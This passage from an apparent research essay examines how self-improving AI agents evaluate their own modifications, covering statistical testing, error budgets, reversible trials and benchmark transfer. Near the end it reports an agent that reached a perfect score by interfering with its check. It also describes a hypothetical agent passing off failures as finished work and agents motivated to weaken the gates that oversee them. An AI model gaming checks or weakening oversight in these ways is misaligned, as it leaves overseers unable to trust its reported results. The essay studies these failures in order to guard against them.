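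Picking the best of many variants makes the problem worse. Suppose 80 variants are equally good and each has an even chance of solving any task. On 200 tasks, their scores have a standard deviation of √(0.25/200), or 3.5 percentage points. The highest of 80 such scores is on average 2.43 standard deviations above the true rate, so the winner will look about 8.6 points better than it is. With 60 tasks, it will look nearly 16 points better.

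Luck can't explain a rise from 20 to 50 per cent on SWE-bench, since the same calculation starting from 20 per cent gives a gain of only about 7 points. But it could easily explain the two-task difference between the Huxley and Darwin systems. On Polyglot, the best agent scored 38 per cent on the tasks used to choose it but 30.7 per cent on the full benchmark, probably because it was chosen for its high score on those tasks. The starting agent scored about 14 per cent on both.

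An agent can reduce the noise by giving both versions the same tasks and counting only the tasks that one version solves and the other doesn't. If the new version alone solves 6.5 per cent of tasks and the old one alone solves 3.5 per cent, about 870 tasks are enough to detect the 3-point difference. Pairing doesn't remove the bias introduced by picking the winner, so the agent still has to test the winner on new tasks.

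### Fresh tests and a budget for mistakes

In *Statistical Gödel Machines*, Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025) separate the data an agent uses to find a change from the data it uses to confirm it. They tried this on a program that learns to classify images. A lower learning rate improved accuracy by 11.7 points on the development images and 11.9 points on fresh draws from a separate pool, so the system adopted it. The best of three further candidates then gained 0.43 points on the development images. In 25,000 fresh draws, the candidate was right and the current version wrong 401 times, while the reverse happened 405 times, so the system kept the current version.

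Fresh data don't remove the multiple testing problem, so Wu and colleagues also use an error budget, much as Weinstein's agent does when it plans its paradigm shifts. If the total budget is δ, test number k may have an error rate of

δ / (k(k + 1))

These rates add up to at most δ however many tests there are. If δ is 5 per cent, the rate is 2.5 per cent for the first test and 0.045 per cent for the tenth. Detecting the difference between 53 and 50 per cent without pairing then takes about 4,400 tasks per version in the first test, 9,600 in the tenth and 14,800 in the eightieth.

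A sequential test can save some of this work by stopping as soon as the evidence is strong enough. Repeating an ordinary test until it passes would give more chances for a false alarm, so Wu and colleagues use a method based on betting. The agent starts with an imaginary stake of $1 and bets a quarter of its stake on the new version at each fresh task. The stake grows by a quarter if only the new version succeeds, shrinks by a quarter if only the old one does, and otherwise stays the same. If the new version is no better, these bets are fair at best, so the chance that the stake ever reaches $40 is at most 1 in 40. The agent can therefore check after every task and accept the change when the stake reaches $40. In the example with a 3-point difference, this takes roughly 830 tasks. If the new version alone solved 20 per cent of tasks and the old one alone solved 2 per cent, it would take about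 95.

Caution can also make an agent miss good changes. In one of Wu and colleagues' simulations, a weak but real improvement had a 29 per cent chance of passing at the usual 5 per cent level, but less than a 5 per cent chance if it was the tenth change tested. In another, a quick check let bad changes through in three runs out of four. The strict rule accepted none of them, but the final success rate rose only from 75.8 to 77.7 per cent, and the testing increased about ninefold. A simpler rule without a shared budget did equally well in that simulation. Wu and colleagues also prove that if there is a limit to how strong the evidence from each test can be, an agent on a fixed budget will only ever accept a finite number of changes.

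A looser rule can let small losses add up. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (2026) builds on this method but can tolerate a change that might make the agent slightly worse. If 20 successive changes each lower the agent's score by half a point, it loses 10 points even though every change passed its test.

Wu and colleagues also distinguish evidence for a new model from evidence for the procedure that trained it, which matters for any agent revising its inference procedure. If one model trained with a lower learning rate beats the current model on thousands of fresh examples, the agent has good evidence for adopting that model but not for adopting the lower rate, because another training run might have turned out differently. To justify changing the training procedure, the agent has to compare many fresh runs of both procedures, since testing a single run on more examples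 doesn't show how other runs would turn out.

### Trials that an agent can undo

An agent needs less evidence to adopt a change it can reverse. Suppose a change has a 30 per cent chance of raising its success rate by 20 percentage points and a 70 per cent chance of lowering it by 20. If the agent adopts the change permanently for its next 1,000 tasks, it expects to solve 0.7 × 200 − 0.3 × 200 = 80 fewer than it would without the change. If it instead tries the change on the first 100 tasks, learns from them whether the change helps, and reverts it if it doesn't, it expects to solve 0.3 × 200 − 0.7 × 20 = 46 more.

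The Darwin Gödel Machine makes every edit reversible by keeping earlier agents in an archive. Only about half the new agents in its SWE-bench run could still edit code, but the parents of the broken ones remained in the archive unchanged. Wang, Piękos and colleagues describe an older method, Schmidhuber's Success-Story Algorithm. At each checkpoint, it undoes the series of recent self-modifications that haven't been followed by a higher long-term rate of reward.

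Wu and colleagues point out that restoring old code doesn't recover the resources an agent spent or the opportunities it met while running the changed version. The agent may also have deleted files or sent messages during the trial. Zhang, Hu and colleagues ran their agents in isolated environments for a similar reason, but an isolated trial may not show how a change works elsewhere. The agent also needs a way to undo changes that those changes can't disable. In *Ouroboros* (2026), a coding agent may rewrite its own code and instructions, but a human operator keeps the power to shut it down or restore an earlier version.

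### What a benchmark gain shows about other reasoning

Some of the Darwin system's improvements carried over to other models and benchmarks. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet replaced the model used in the SWE-bench run, the starting agent solved 19 per cent of tasks and the improved one 59.5 per cent. The agent developed on SWE-bench also raised the starting agent's score on Polyglot from 14.2 to 28.9 per cent. But the agent developed on Polyglot raised the SWE-bench score only from 20 to 24.5 per cent. Its advantage over the starting agent on Polyglot shrank to little more than one point with either of two other models, so some of its changes seem to have suited one model in particular.

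All these tests involve programming, and they score only whether a solution works. Suppose an agent solves 50 tasks out of 100 and reports that it couldn't solve the rest. A change to its code then makes it submit a solution to every task, and five of the extra solutions happen to work. Its score rises to 55, but it now presents 45 failures as finished work. A benchmark that also scored the agent's confidence, for example with the Brier score, could penalise this change.

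An agent can also improve its results on every test it has while losing the ability to learn. *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2025) describes an agent that sorts points on a line into two classes using the sign of a polynomial, and can raise the polynomial's degree whenever it expects to gain. A polynomial of degree 19 can match any labels on 20 points. If the labels came from coin flips, the agent could keep raising the degree until it fitted them all, and still predict the next label no better than chance.

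Wang, Dorchen and Jin prove that an agent can be sure of learning from a limited sample, whatever fixed process produces the data, only if the set of all predictors its changes could ever lead to has a finite VC dimension. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set of points that the predictors can label in every possible way. They propose that the agent accept a change only if it reduces the error on held-out data by a set margin and the new predictors belong to a limited family chosen in advance. The agent can then reuse the same held-out data for any number of changes, because the margin allows for the predictor in the family whose error on that data most understates its true error.

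If no predictor in the chosen family fits the world well, the agent effectively has a misspecified model. The second gate, which protects it from fitting noise, then also stops it from adopting a better family.

### Changes that alter the judge

In a side experiment with the Darwin Gödel Machine, one agent got a perfect score by interfering with the check instead of fixing the problem. An agent can also get misleading results without gaming the check, for example if it rewrites both the program that answers questions and the program that marks the answers.

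| | Old marker | New marker |
|---|---|---|
| Old answers | 60% | 78% |
| New answers | 61% | 80% |

The agent's score rises from 60 per cent before the change to 80 per cent afterwards, mostly because the new marker gives higher marks for the same work. Either marker alone shows a gain of only one or two points. The agent should therefore score old and new answers with the same marker. To find out which marker is better, it needs some answers that it can check without using either, for instance by running a program to see whether it works.

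A change can also affect the test in less obvious ways. If it leads the agent to take on easier tasks, the agent's success rate will rise even if its reasoning is no better. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* runs the old and new versions of the agent on the same tasks and subtracts an allowance for how the change alters the conditions in which the agent judges it. Wu and colleagues say this combination of methods has not been proved safe.

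An agent can use its current criterion for judging changes to decide whether to replace that criterion. Schmidhuber's original Gödel machine may change its utility function, or the condition a change must satisfy, only if it proves that the new one is better by the old one's standard. This prevents the agent from adopting a lenient criterion merely because that criterion meets its own standard. But a faulty criterion may also rule out its own correction, just as a prior under which past patterns are likely to reverse gives a low expected score to a prior that would learn from them.

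Wu and colleagues don't let the agent edit the tests, the confirmation data or the record of its remaining error budget, and a change to any of these needs a separate justification. Wang, Dorchen and Jin note that an agent trying to pass its gates has a reason to weaken them. They suggest making the gates impossible to edit, having someone else enforce them, or requiring every change to a gate to preserve the same limit on what the agent can learn to predict. They don't claim to have solved the regress that results when each protection needs protecting in turn. In *Ouroboros*, several models review each change to the code, and a change to the limits of that review needs its own review.
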